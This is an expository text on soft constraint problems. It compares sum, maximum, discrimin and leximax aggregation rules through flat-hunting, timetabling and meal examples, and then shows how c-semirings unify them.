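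The repair is already in the table. One constraint grades rent, another grades commute and noise together, and the sum of the two gives the right order in both rows. Fishburn introduced this kind of decomposition in the 1960s, and decision theorists now call it generalised additive independence. The value of an option is still a sum, but each term may depend on a group of attributes, and the groups may overlap. In an example from Gonzales and Perny (2004), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, a diner's choice of starter depends on the main course, and so does the choice of wine, while dessert is a separate matter. The value of a meal is then

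*u*₁(starter, main course) + *u*₂(main course, wine) + *u*₃(dessert).

With five choices for each part of the meal, this takes 25 + 25 + 5 = 55 numbers, instead of 625 for a table of all possible meals. A plain sum, with 20 numbers, is at one extreme of this family, and the full table is at the other. Gonzales and Perny consider it unreasonable in practice to question someone about functions of more than three attributes. In *GAI Networks for Decision Making under Certainty*, they adapt their questioning method to choices without risk.

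A weighted constraint problem has the same form, where each group is the scope of a constraint. A modeller who knows which attributes interact can therefore put them in the same scope and keep the sum rule.

The modeller could also choose different attributes. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention a diner who likes variety and so prefers steak tomorrow after pizza today, and vice versa. They report that many authors blame such failures of independence on poorly structured attributes and would add variety as a separate attribute. Our tenant could similarly replace commute and noise with expected hours of sleep. That works if lost sleep is the only reason commute and noise interact, but someone still has to estimate sleep from the two, and that estimate has to account for the interaction.

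Degrees that correctly rank options with known outcomes may fail when we average them over uncertain outcomes. Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, consider a person with utility 5 when healthy and wealthy, 2 when only healthy, 1 when only wealthy and 0 when neither. A sum can reproduce that order, for instance with 2 for health and 1 for wealth. Now suppose one gamble gives all four outcomes equal chances, so its expected utility is 2. Another gives an even chance of having both or neither, so its expected utility is 2.5. The chances of health and of wealth are each one half in both gambles, so any sum of a health term and a wealth term would rate the gambles equally.

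### Many small violations against one large one

A school planner might assign a penalty of 50 to leaving a class without a teacher for a week and a penalty of 1 for each teacher who doesn't get a free Friday. With 40 teachers, the Friday penalties add up to at most 40, so covering the class always takes precedence. If the school merges with another and has 80 teachers, a timetable that leaves the class without a teacher but gives every teacher a free Friday beats one that covers the class but denies 51 teachers a free Friday, although nobody has changed their mind about how bad either outcome is.

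This can happen with any finite degrees. If a small violation has degree *s* and a large one *M*, more than *M*/*s* small violations outweigh the large one. Bistarelli and colleagues compare the sum rule with utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by the total of individual utilities, and critics of utilitarianism have long raised the same objection. Letting small violations outweigh a large one isn't always a fault, since fifty-one spoiled weekends may well be worse than one class without lessons for a week. The OECD uses the term "compensability" for cases where a strong performance in one dimension offsets a deficit in another, and warns that it might be undesirable in environmental matters.

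If the planner does want the class to come first, the planner could give the abandoned class the top degree. This prevents any trade, but it makes all timetables equally bad when the school has to abandon the class. A larger finite penalty works until the next merger. The planner could also combine all the Friday wishes into a single constraint with a degree of at most 40, which would work for any number of teachers. That constraint would have a very large scope, and once its degree reached 40, denying more wishes would not raise the penalty.

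When the number of constraints is fixed, compensation often has a limit anyway. C's commute has degree 3, so even a flat next door to the office can gain only 3 on it, which makes up for at most 150 euros of rent. Bouyssou and Pirlot similarly point out that when a firm compares an investment in software with one in the cocaine market, restricted solvability doesn't require that some level of profit would make the second as good as the first.

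### Compromises that no weights select

Three other flats are all quiet but differ in rent and commute. The first costs 1,000 euros and is 80 minutes from work, the second costs 1,500 euros and is 30 minutes away, and the third costs 1,300 euros and is 60 minutes away. Their linear degrees for rent and commute are (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). No flat is at least as good as another on both attributes, and many people would take the third.

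No pair of weights selects the compromise. With weight *a* for rent and *b* for commute, the totals are 10*b* for the cheap flat, 10*a* for the flat near work and 6*a* + 6*b* for the compromise. The first two totals average 5*a* + 5*b*, and at least one of them is no higher than that, so the compromise always loses to one of the extremes. Someone who gradually raises the weight of rent will see the winner jump from the flat near work to the cheap one, and could easily conclude that no sensible compromise exists. A compromise at (4, 4) would win with equal weights, because its total would be lower than the average of the extremes.

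Rejecting (6, 6) would make sense if the tenant could live in each extreme flat for half the year, which would give average degrees of (5, 5). People can mix options this way when they divide a budget between projects, but rarely when they choose a flat.

Squaring each violation before adding changes the result. With equal weights, the totals become 100, 100 and 72, so the compromise comes first. It stays first as long as neither weight is more than about 1.78 times the other. With equal weights, any power above about 1.36 also puts the compromise first.

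The tenant's choice of the compromise is a reason to reshape the degrees. Moving from the compromise to the cheap flat would save 300 euros and add 20 minutes, so a tenant who refuses values those minutes at more than 15 euros each. Moving from the compromise to the flat near work would save 30 minutes and add 200 euros, so a tenant who also refuses that move values those minutes at less than 6.67 euros each. No constant exchange rate is consistent with both refusals, so linear degrees cannot describe this tenant's preferences.

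A sum can select any option that no rival matches or beats on every attribute. Here, fixed penalties for exceeding 1,300 euros or 60 minutes would select the compromise, because it is the only option that breaks neither limit. The same method works for any other such option if we set the limits at its own values. A single choice therefore can't rule out that a person's preferences fit a sum. Only a pattern of choices can, such as the reversal between the quiet street and the loud one.

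### Sums of higher powers

Squaring made large violations count for more, and higher powers go further in the same direction. For the original three flats, the totals are:

| Power | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | A, C, B |
| 2 | 25 | 27 | 18 | C, A, B |
| 3 | 125 | 81 | 54 | C, B, A |

These are the same three orders that we got by raising the weight of rent to 2 and then 4. We can't tell from the ranking of these flats alone whether a tenant cares a great deal about rent or dislikes any single large violation. A fourth flat at 1,000 euros, quiet and 55 minutes away, would help us tell. Its degrees are (0, 5, 0). With a rent weight of 4, its total is 5 and it comes first, while with cubed degrees its total is 125 and it shares last place with A.

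As the power grows, the result depends more on the worst degree. Let *M* be the worst degree of an option, *m* the number of constraints and *p* the power. The sum of the powers is at least *M*ᵖ and at most *m* · *M*ᵖ. Taking the *p*-th root doesn't change the ranking and gives a value between *M* and *m*^(1/*p*) · *M*. With three constraints, the upper bound is 3 times the worst degree for *p* = 1, about 1.73 times for *p* = 2 and about 1.12 times for *p* = 10. The values therefore approach those of the maximum rule, which ranks options by their worst degree alone.

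The power needed depends on how close the worst degrees are. If one option's worst degree is *k* times another's, the option with the lower worst degree is sure to rank ahead once *k*ᵖ exceeds *m*. For A and B, with worst degrees of 5 and 3, a power of 2.2 is enough. For worst degrees of 5 and 4.9, it could take a power of about 55. B and C both have a worst degree of 3, so the maximum rule can't separate them, but C stays ahead of B at every finite power because B has an additional violation.

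### Objections that survive any choice of degrees

The missing compromise comes from the degrees, since using a different curve for each attribute fixes it while still adding up the violations. Changing the curves for the individual wishes doesn't fix the merged school problem if the number of constraints can grow without limit and each broken wish still adds at least some fixed amount. The reversal between streets persists under every curve, because the noise term cancels whatever its shape.

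Even the last two are objections to adding over narrow scopes. A single constraint over all attributes can represent any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options by giving each option a suitable degree, but with only one constraint there is nothing to add. The sum rule is useful only to the extent that preferences split into small groups of attributes, which depends on the person or institution who holds them. When almost all the attributes interact, one could keep the narrow scopes and replace plain addition with an ordered weighted average or a Choquet integral, which let the weight of a violation depend on the other violations. No sum can represent the preferences of a person who can't compare some of the options, because two totals are always comparable.

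## What ranking do we get by counting only the worst violation?

The worst degree of violation is 5 for flat A and 3 for flats B and C. The maximum rule therefore puts B and C level in first place and A last, although A came first when we added the same degrees. The rule gives each option the value

*V*(*x*) = max(*v*₁(*x*), *v*₂(*x*), …, *v*ₘ(*x*)),

and a solver looks for an option that makes this value as small as possible.

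### Possibilistic and fuzzy constraints

Constraint programmers call a problem with this rule a possibilistic constraint problem. In Schiex's version, where each constraint has a single priority, an option's value is the priority of the most important constraint it breaks. A fuzzy constraint problem uses degrees of satisfaction instead. An option's value is its smallest degree of satisfaction, which the solver tries to maximize. Bellman and Zadeh proposed this way of combining goals and constraints in 1970, well before constraint programming became a field, according to *Computing improved optimal solutions to max–min flexible constraint satisfaction problems* (Dubois and Fortemps, 1999).

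The two kinds of problem are the same thing with the scale turned upside down. Each of the tenant's membership functions was 1 minus a tenth of the linear degree of violation, which gives:

| Flat | Violation | Largest | Satisfaction | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0, 0) | 5 | (0.5, 1, 1) | 0.5 |
| B | (3, 3, 3) | 3 | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 |
| C | (3, 3, 0) | 3 | (0.7, 0.7, 1) | 0.7 |

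In every row, the smallest satisfaction is 1 minus a tenth of the largest violation. Any function *n* that reverses the order of the degrees has the same effect, because the constraint with the largest *v* then has the smallest *n*(*v*):

min(*n*(*v*₁), …, *n*(*v*ₘ)) = *n*(max(*v*₁, …, *v*ₘ)).

For the tenant's two scales, the match holds up to degree 10, where satisfaction reaches 0.

The maximum rule is a systematic version of relaxing limits by hand. The tenant had to choose which limit to relax, and that choice determined the flat. Under the maximum rule, all the limits are relaxed together, one degree at a time. After three steps they are 1,150 euros, 45 minutes and 56 dB, and B and C both become acceptable. A becomes acceptable only at the fifth step. C's lower noise doesn't make it acceptable any earlier than B, because its rent and commute rule it out until the third step, as B's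 do.

### Why count only the worst?

One reason is that the rule needs only a common order of degrees, not distances between them. Fortemps and Pirlot (2004), in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, argue that this suits degrees of satisfaction, which are subjective and hard to measure even when people write them as numbers. But Dubois and Fortemps call the common order a strong assumption.

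A second reason is that small gains can never outweigh a large failure, however many there are. Under the sum rule, 51 denied Fridays in the merged school outweighed a class without a teacher. Under the maximum rule, a timetable that covers the class has a value of at most 1 and one that leaves it without a teacher has a value of 50, however many teachers the school employs. Dubois and Fortemps compare this to a veto, because one very low degree of satisfaction is enough to reject an option, however well it satisfies the other constraints. Rossi and colleagues call the approach pessimistic and think it useful, or even necessary, in critical applications such as medicine and aerospace.

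The rule also favours balanced options. Of the three quiet flats with degrees (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6) for rent and commute, the maximum rule selects the third, because its worst violation is 6 and the others' is 10. No weighted sum of the linear degrees selected that flat.

Repeating a constraint makes no difference either, because max(5, 5) is 5. This is useful when several people contribute to a list of wishes, or when two constraints partly measure the same thing. If the tenant and a flatmate both enter the rent limit, the sum rule counts rent twice and C, with a total of 9, overtakes A, with 10, while the maximum rule gives the same values as before.

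A more formal argument comes from logic. An option should satisfy the rent, commute and noise constraints, so the combination rule ought to behave like "and". Dubois and Fortemps credit Bellman and Giertz with a 1973 proof that the minimum is the only choice if graded "and" and "or" are to keep the usual laws of logic, except the law that every condition is either true or false and the law that no condition is both. This argument is persuasive if the constraints are requirements that an option can meet to some extent, but less so for a list of advantages and disadvantages, where people expect one thing to make up for another.

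### The worst-off person and the worst criterion

Bistarelli and colleagues compare fuzzy constraints to egalitarianism and the sum rule to utilitarianism. Egalitarianism, as they use the term, judges an outcome by the utility of the person who has the least.

The comparison fits best when each constraint represents a different person. Bouveret and Lemaître consider such problems in *Finding leximin-optimal solutions using constraint programming*, including staff rosters and the sharing of an observation satellite. They rule out the sum for these cases because it can leave huge differences between people. They also assume that utilities are comparable between people, which is another form of the common scale.

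The argument from fairness doesn't apply to the tenant, because all three constraints concern one person rather than several. The tenant needs some other reason to use the maximum rule, for instance that a bad enough failure on any one attribute would make the flat unbearable.

### The drowning effect

C has the same rent and commute as B and is 6 dB quieter, but the maximum rule ranks them equally. C Pareto-dominates B, meaning that it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Because the two tie, someone using the rule may choose B.

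Researchers call this the drowning effect because the worst violation drowns out differences among the smaller ones. Bouveret and Lemaître give an extreme example in which one decision gives everyone a utility of 0, and another gives one person 0 and everyone else 1,000. The two decisions tie because the smallest utility is 0 in both.

The effect is most serious when every option has a large violation. Every flat on the market costs at least 1,150 euros, so every flat has a value of at least 3. Among the flats at that rent, commutes of up to 45 minutes and noise of up to 56 dB have no effect on the ranking. If the school has to leave some class without a teacher, none of the 80 wishes for a free Friday affects the ranking either.

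It takes only three constraints to produce the effect. Rossi and colleagues give an example of planning a lunch and a swim, with these degrees of satisfaction for some of the combinations:

- meat with red wine 0.7, and meat with white wine 0.3
- meat at noon 0.8, and meat at one o'clock 1
- lunch at one and a swim at two 0, and any other pair of times 1

Fish with white wine at noon satisfies everything. If the restaurant runs out of fish, the best possible value is 0.7, with red wine, and three plans reach it: lunch at noon with a swim at two, lunch at noon with a swim at three, and lunch at one with a swim at three. Meat is preferable at one o'clock, so the last plan is better than the others, but all three get the same value because the red wine limits each to 0.7.

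At least one of the options with the best value is always Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option dominates it, so a single best option is always Pareto-optimal. When several options tie for the best value, some of them may be dominated. Such ties are common when there are few degrees and many options.

The tie between B and C also shows that the maximum rule violates independence, so no sum of separate functions for rent, commute and noise can reproduce its ranking. A flat at 50 dB beats one at 56 dB if rent and commute are within their limits, but the two tie if both cost 1,150 euros and are 45 minutes away.

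Drowning happens for the same reason that repeating a constraint is harmless. Combining a degree of 3 with another 3 gives 3, so B's third violation adds nothing to the other two. Bistarelli and colleagues prove that, with more than two degrees, no combination rule can both ignore repetition and rank every improvement higher.

A common repair in fuzzy optimisation is to find one option with the best value, then search for the largest total improvement over it that makes no constraint worse. The result is Pareto-optimal. Dubois and Fortemps object that this method abandons the original idea halfway, since the first stage does not allow constraints to compensate for each other, while the second adds up their improvements.

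### Ignoring what two options have in common

Fargier, Lang and Schiex proposed lexicographic constraints in 1993 to overcome the drowning effect. In *Refinements of the maximin approach to decision-making in fuzzy environment* (1996), Dubois, Fargier and Prade considered the maximum rule's ranking natural for constraints that can't compensate for each other, but very coarse. They studied two refinements, both of which keep every strict preference of the maximum rule and break some of its ties.

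The discrimin order leaves out the constraints on which two options agree, and applies the maximum rule to the rest. If *D*(*x*, *y*) is the set of constraints that give *x* and *y* different degrees, then *x* ranks above *y* when

max of *v*ᵢ(*x*) over *D*(*x*, *y*) < max of *v*ᵢ(*y*) over *D*(*x*, *y*).

B and C differ only in noise, where B has 3 and C has 0, so C ranks above B. A and C differ in rent and commute, where A's worst degree is 5 and C's is 3, so C ranks above A. A and B differ in all three, and B ranks above A as before.

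In 1977, Behringer defined an order on distributions of goods under the name "no reason for regret". A new distribution is better than the old one if at least one person gains and everyone who loses is still better off than the person who gains was before. Dubois and Fortemps prove that this is exactly the discrimin order. We can apply it to the move from A to C by treating the constraints as people. Rent gains because its violation falls from 5 to 3. Commute loses because its violation rises from 0 to 3, but 3 is still better than rent's original 5.

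Discrimin can leave options unranked in an awkward way. Fortemps and Pirlot give an example that we can translate into three quiet flats:

| Flat | Rent (euros) | Commute (minutes) | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,100 | 60 | (2, 6) |
| Q | 1,300 | 55 | (6, 5) |
| R | 1,250 | 60 | (5, 6) |

P and Q differ on both attributes and both have a worst degree of 6, so neither ranks above the other. The same goes for Q and R. But P and R have the same commute and P is cheaper, so P ranks above R. If "neither is better" meant "equally good", P would be as good as Q and Q as good as R, so P and R would be equally good. We therefore can't describe the discrimin order by giving each flat a single value.

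In return, repeating a constraint still doesn't change the discrimin ranking. A second copy of the rent constraint either adds nothing to the comparison or adds a degree that is already in it.

### Comparing the second worst, and so on

The leximax order sorts the degrees of each option from worst to best and compares the sorted lists. If the worst degrees are equal, it compares the second worst, and continues until it finds a difference. For degrees of satisfaction, the same order starts from the smallest, and most authors call it leximin. The sorted lists for the flats are:

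- A: 5, 0, 0
- B: 3, 3, 3
- C: 3, 3, 0

B and C tie on the first two places, and C wins on the third. A loses to both on the first. The ranking is C, B, A, the same as with discrimin.

The two refinements give different results in an example from Fortemps and Pirlot, where a manager assigns five tasks to five workers. The numbers below show how satisfied each worker is with their task.

| Assignment | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 | Worker 5 |
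|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

No task would give worker 1 more than 0.4, so all three assignments are optimal if only the minimum counts. Discrimin eliminates the first assignment because each of the others gives two workers a higher degree and no worker a lower one. It leaves the second and third tied, since they differ only for workers 3 and 5, and the lower of those two workers' degrees is 0.6 in both assignments. Leximin compares the sorted degrees, which are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 for the second and 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 for the third, so the third wins.

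Leximax can compare any two options, and they tie only if their sorted lists are identical. It therefore treats constraints as interchangeable. Q and R tie because each has one 6 and one 5, regardless of which belongs to rent. Dubois, Fargier and Prade describe the order as combining the egalitarian and utilitarian views. It gives priority to the worst degree, but the number of bad degrees counts too.

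Repeating a constraint can therefore change the ranking again. Suppose one flat has degrees 5 for rent and 4 for commute, and another has 3 for rent and 5 for commute. Their sorted lists are (5, 4) and (5, 3), so the second flat is better. If the commute constraint is entered twice, the lists become (5, 4, 4) and (5, 5, 3), and the first flat is better.

Dubois and Fortemps use a small scheduling problem to show how much the refinements can add. One job must finish before two others can start, and those two can run at the same time. If the unit is hours, satisfaction with the length of each job rises steadily from 0 at two hours to 1 at four. One follow-up job is urgent, and satisfaction with its finishing time falls from 1 at hour 4 to 0 at hour 8. For the other, it falls from 1 at hour 6 to 0 at hour 8.

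The first job and the urgent one limit the whole plan. Giving them three hours each scores 0.5 for both lengths and for finishing at hour 6, and no other choice has a better minimum. If the remaining job starts at hour 3, it can take from three to four hours without changing the minimum. If we fix the jobs that can't improve and apply the rule again, the remaining job gets three and a half hours and scores 0.75 for both its length and its finishing time. This plan is the best under both refinements.

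Neither refinement helps a tenant who finds the maximum rule too strict. A flat that costs 1,245 euros, is 54.5 minutes from work and has 59.8 dB of noise has degrees (4.9, 4.9, 4.9), so it beats A under the maximum rule, discrimin and leximax. Compared with A, it saves the tenant 5 euros but has a much longer commute and a much louder street. Rounding to whole degrees would turn its list into (5, 5, 5), and A would then win under leximax. Under the maximum rule, rounding can create a tie but never reverses an order. Anyone who uses leximax should therefore make the levels coarse enough that a difference of one level matters.

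### What would make somebody want one of these rules?

Fortemps and Pirlot identify properties that single out each rule. They present these properties as questions to put to the decision maker, not as principles that every rational person must accept.

The maximum rule, discrimin and leximax all have a property called strong reversal. Suppose that A is at least as good as B, and that B doesn't fail any constraint completely. Then we must be able to make A worse than B by worsening A on any single constraint. For the tenant, this means that enough noise would have to ruin even a cheap flat next to the office. If the tenant also has a mild preference for a balcony, and the lack of one could never ruin a flat, none of the three rules fits a scale that counts "no balcony" as complete failure. The tenant could instead cap the balcony constraint at a low degree of violation.

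The rules differ in how they treat equal degrees. Discrimin satisfies independence, so a constraint on which two options have the same degree doesn't affect their order. Leximax satisfies a stronger version, in which equal degrees at the same place in the two sorted lists don't affect the order even if they come from different constraints. The maximum rule satisfies neither version of independence.

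### Turning leximax into a sum

Leximax satisfies independence, and with finitely many levels of violation we can also write it as a sum. One way is to raise the degrees to a high enough power before adding them. If every level above zero is at least *k* times the one below and there are *m* constraints, any power *p* with *k*ᵖ > *m* is enough, because one violation at a higher level then outweighs *m* violations at the next level down. For the three flats, cubing the degrees already gave the leximax order.

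The weights that Bistarelli and colleagues construct from the order of priorities alone also give the leximax order. Number the levels from the mildest upwards, leaving out full satisfaction, and let *n*ᵢ be the number of violations that could occur at level *i*. The weights are

*f*₁ = 1
*f*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ₋₁ · (*n*ᵢ₋₁ + 1).

In the market example, the levels are 3 and 5. Degree 3 has weight 1. Up to three constraints can have degree 3, so degree 5 has weight 1 · (3 + 1) = 4. C has two violations of degree 3 and scores 2. B has three and scores 3. A has one violation of degree 5 and scores 4.

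This works because all the possible violations below level *i* together weigh exactly *f*ᵢ − 1. That is true for the second level, since *n*₁ violations of weight 1 add up to *n*₁, and *f*₂ is *n*₁ + 1. If it is true for level *i*, then adding the violations at that level gives

(*f*ᵢ − 1) + *n*ᵢ · *f*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ · (*n*ᵢ + 1) − 1 = *f*ᵢ₊₁ − 1,

so it is true for the next level as well. One extra violation at a higher level therefore always outweighs any difference further down. The sum ranks options by the number of violations at the top level, then by the number at the next level, and so on, which is the leximax order.

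The weights work like the places in a decimal number, where one hundred is more than the tens and units can add up to. With the earlier weights of 1, 5 and 15 for four weak constraints, two medium ones and one strong one, the total ranges from 0 to 29. There are 5 · 3 · 2 = 30 possible combinations of counts, so each has its own total. A total of 22 can only come from one strong violation, one medium and two weak, because 22 = 15 + 5 + 2.

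The calculation starts from the mildest level and moves up one level at a time. This doesn't work on a continuous scale, where another degree always lies between any two, so there is no next level. No single number per option can represent leximax there, whether or not it comes from a sum. With two constraints, an option with degrees (*r*, 0) is better than one with (*r*, *r*) for any degree *r* above zero, so there must be a gap between their numbers. The gaps for different values of *r* can't overlap, because an option with a lower worst degree always ranks higher. Each gap therefore contains a different fraction, but a continuous scale has more degrees than there are fractions, so there can't be a gap for every degree.

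A modeller can divide the scale into finitely many levels, but the weights grow quickly. If three constraints share ten levels, the top weight is 4⁹ = 262,144. With a hundred levels it is 4⁹⁹, which has 60 digits. A 64-bit integer can hold the weights for about thirty levels. Bistarelli and colleagues point out that the number of digits grows only in proportion to the number of levels, so a computer can still write the weights down, and any program for weighted problems can then solve the leximax version. Bouveret and Lemaître find such formulas unreasonable once the range of utilities becomes large, and object that the sum hides what the order means.

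The weights also depend on how many constraints there are. Adding a fifth weak constraint changes the weights from 1, 5 and 15 to 1, 6 and 18, so the school's planner would have to recalculate them whenever the staff grows.

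## How does a semiring cover adding, taking the worst and other rules?

The sum rule, the maximum rule and leximax each merge an option's degrees into one value and then determine which of two values is better. A semiring has a separate operation for each step. The c-semiring, short for constraint-based semiring, is the kind suited to soft constraints. It is written (*A*, +, ×, **0**, **1**) and consists of a set of degrees *A*, an operation + that compares degrees, an operation × that combines them, and the degrees **0** for "unacceptable" and **1** for "perfect".

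In a semiring, + and × need not be ordinary addition and multiplication. For costs, × means ordinary addition and + means taking the smaller of two numbers. An unacceptable option has infinite cost and a perfect one has cost zero, so **0** is ∞ and **1** is the number 0.

### What the axioms mean for preferences

Bistarelli and colleagues require the following of all degrees *a*, *b* and *c*:

| Axiom | Meaning |
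|---|---|
| *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* and (*a* + *b*) + *c* = *a* + (*b* + *c*) | The best of several degrees doesn't depend on the sequence of comparisons. |
| *a* + *a* = *a* | Comparing a degree with itself changes nothing. |
| *a* × *b* = *b* × *a* and (*a* × *b*) × *c* = *a* × (*b* × *c*) | The order and grouping of the constraints don't matter. |
| *a* + **0** = *a* | Every degree is at least as good as "unacceptable". |
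| *a* × **0** = **0** | One unacceptable degree makes the whole option unacceptable. |
| *a* + **1** = **1** | No degree is better than "perfect". |
| *a* × **1** = *a* | A perfectly satisfied constraint leaves the value as it was. |
| *a* × (*b* + *c*) = (*a* × *b*) + (*a* × *c*) | Picking the better of two degrees and then combining it with a third gives the same result as combining first and picking afterwards. |

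A plain semiring doesn't need *a* + *a* = *a* or *a* + **1** = **1**, and the result of × may depend on the order of the constraints.

The operation + defines an order on the degrees. We say that *a* ≤ *b* when *a* + *b* = *b*, which means that *b* is at least as good as *a*. Better degrees are higher in this order, even when they are smaller numbers. With costs, for example, 5 ≤ 3 because the better of 5 and 3 is 3.

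This convention comes from the 1999 comparison of the two frameworks. Bistarelli and colleagues define the order the other way round in their 2026 retrospective. Their list of instances also pairs non-negative costs with the maximum, but it should be the minimum, because the maximum would treat the higher-cost option as better.

The order behaves as an order should:

- *a* ≤ *a*, because *a* + *a* = *a*.
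- If *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *a*, then *b* = *a* + *b* = *a*.
- If *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c*, then *a* + *c* = *a* + (*b* + *c*) = (*a* + *b*) + *c* = *b* + *c* = *c*, so *a* ≤ *c*.

Two facts about × follow. The first is that × is monotone, so improving one degree never makes the combined value worse. If *a* ≤ *b*, then

(*a* × *c*) + (*b* × *c*) = (*a* + *b*) × *c* = *b* × *c*,

which means that *a* × *c* ≤ *b* × *c*. The combined value may stay the same, however, so the axioms allow the drowning effect.

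The second fact is that combining never raises a value:

(*a* × *b*) + *a* = (*a* × *b*) + (*a* × **1**) = *a* × (*b* + **1**) = *a* × **1** = *a*,

so *a* × *b* ≤ *a*. One more constraint can leave an option where it was or make it worse, but it can't work as a bonus. It follows that the best value under some of the constraints is an upper limit on the best value under all of them. If no flat scores above 0.7 on rent alone, no flat scores above 0.7 overall.

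### Choosing a meal

A soft constraint problem usually has several constraints with different scopes. Bistarelli and colleagues define two operations that turn constraints into other constraints.

Combination merges two constraints into one whose scope contains the attributes of both. If the scopes are *S*₁ and *S*₂, the new constraint gives an assignment *t* the degree

(*c*₁ ⊗ *c*₂)(*t*) = *c*₁(*t* on *S*₁) × *c*₂(*t* on *S*₂).

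Projection removes attributes from a constraint. The projection of *c* onto a smaller set of attributes *W* gives an assignment *t* of those attributes the degree

(*c* ⇓ *W*)(*t*) = *c*(*u*₁) + *c*(*u*₂) + …,

where *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are all the ways to complete *t*. When any two degrees are comparable, this is the value of the best completion.

We can reuse the lunch example without the swim. One constraint grades the pairing of main course and wine, with satisfaction 1 for fish with white wine, 0.8 for fish with red, 0.7 for meat with red and 0.3 for meat with white. The other grades the main course alone, with 0.6 for fish and 1 for meat. In the fuzzy c-semiring, × is the minimum and + is the maximum. To use costs instead, we can charge 1 for each missing tenth of satisfaction, so fish costs 4 under the main-course constraint, and fish with red wine costs 2 under the pairing constraint.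 In the c-semiring for costs, × is addition and + is the minimum.

| Meal | Satisfaction (pairing, main course) | Fuzzy value | Cost (pairing, main course) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, white wine | 1, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0, 4 | 4 |
| Fish, red wine | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.6 | 2, 4 | 6 |
| Meat, red wine | 0.7, 1 | 0.7 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| Meat, white wine | 0.3, 1 | 0.3 | 7, 0 | 7 |

Meat with red wine wins under both rules. The fuzzy rule ties the two fish meals because the 0.6 for fish is the lowest value in each, while adding costs ranks the meal with white wine higher. The two rules can also pick different winners. If the degree for meat drops from 1 to 0.8, meat with red wine still has a fuzzy value of 0.7 and still wins under the fuzzy rule. But its total cost rises to 5, so fish with white wine now has the lower total cost.

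With the original degrees, projecting onto the main course gives fish max(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6 and meat max(0.7, 0.3) = 0.7. With costs, it gives fish min(4, 6) = 4 and meat min(3, 7) = 3. A diner who has to order the main course before seeing the wine list can use these numbers, provided the restaurant has both wines. Projecting onto no attributes gives the best value of the whole problem, which is a degree of 0.7 or a cost of 3.

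The last axiom in the list allows a shortcut. The constraint on the main course doesn't mention wine, so we can remove wine from the pairing constraint first. That gives fish 1 and meat 0.7. Combining these with the degrees for the main course gives 0.6 and 0.7, as before. This takes two combinations instead of four, and with fifty wines it would take two instead of a hundred. Solvers rely on this shortcut for large problems.

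### Degrees that are not numbers

Bistarelli and Rossi point out that degrees can be any objects that describe how good a combination of values is, including sets. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl are choosing one meal to share, and each constraint gives the set of people who are happy with a combination. Then × is intersection, because a person has to be happy with both the pairing and the main course. All the axioms hold if + is union, **0** is the empty set and **1** is the set of all three people.

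In this c-semiring, *a* ≤ *b* means that everyone in *a* is also in *b*. A meal that suits Ann and Ben is neither better nor worse than one that suits Ben and Carl. If these are the only two meals, projecting onto no attributes gives the union, which is all three people, although neither meal suits all three. When two degrees are incomparable, + gives the lowest degree that is at least as good as both, which is neither of the two. Bistarelli and colleagues therefore warn that looking for options whose value equals the best value of the problem makes sense only when all degrees are comparable.

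### One table for the known rules

Each rule that we have met corresponds to a choice of degrees and operations.

| Problem | Degrees | + | × | **0** | **1** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | false, true | or | and | false | true |
| Fuzzy | 0 to 1 | maximum | minimum | 0 | 1 |
| Possibilistic | 0 to 1 | minimum | maximum | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilistic | 0 to 1 | maximum | product | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted | 0 to ∞ | minimum | sum | ∞ | 0 |
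| Leximax | lists of violations, and ⊤ | better list in leximax order | merging the lists | ⊤ | empty list |

The fuzzy and possibilistic rows are the same rule with the scale reversed, and a logarithm connects the probabilistic and weighted rows in a similar way. Replacing every probability *a* with the cost −ln *a* turns products into sums, the larger of two probabilities into the smaller of two costs, probability 0 into infinite cost and probability 1 into cost 0. If we read the meals' degrees as probabilities, the products are 0.6, 0.48, 0.7 and 0.3 in table order. The costs are about 0.51, 0.73, 0.36 and 1.20, which rank the meals the same way. Most of these logarithms have infinitely many decimals, so a computer has to round them, which could change the order of two nearly equal options.

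Leximax fits into the table because a degree can be a list. No single number per option can represent leximax on a continuous scale, but the list of an option's violations can. Flat A has the list (5), flat B has (3, 3, 3) and flat C has (3, 3). A fully satisfied constraint adds nothing to the list, so zeros don't appear. Merging the same list into two others never changes which of them leximax ranks higher, so the last axiom holds.

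Lists can also represent whole-number costs. Bistarelli and colleagues write a cost of *k* as a list with *k* copies of the same degree, so merging two lists adds their costs. For example, merging a list of three copies with a list of two gives a list of five. A solver for leximax could therefore solve weighted problems with whole-number costs.

### A rule that adds only among ties

The 1999 paper also contains a new rule, which uses the minimum of satisfaction first and a sum to break ties. Each degree is a pair (*l*, *k*). The first number is a degree of satisfaction, as in fuzzy constraints, and the second is a score that matters only among equal first numbers. The operations are:

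- (*l*₁, *k*₁) × (*l*₂, *k*₂) is (*l*₁, *k*₁ + *k*₂) if *l*₁ = *l*₂, and otherwise the pair with the smaller *l*.
- (*l*₁, *k*₁) + (*l*₂, *k*₂) is the pair with the larger *l*, or the pair with the larger *k* if *l*₁ = *l*₂.

The paper sets **0** = (0, 0) and **1** = (1, 0), and lets both *l* and *k* range from 0 to 1. With that range, the structure isn't a c-semiring. Two *k* values of 0.6 add up to 1.2, which is outside the range. The pair (1, 0.5) would be better than (1, 0), which is supposed to be perfect. Combining (0.7, 0.2) with another (0.7, 0.2) would give (0.7, 0.4), so a second violation would improve the option.

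All three problems disappear if *k* can be any number that is zero or negative. The bottom of the scale also needs correcting, because (0, 0) × (0, −2) should be (0, 0) but is (0, −2). The simplest solution is to make (0, 0) the only allowed pair with *l* = 0.

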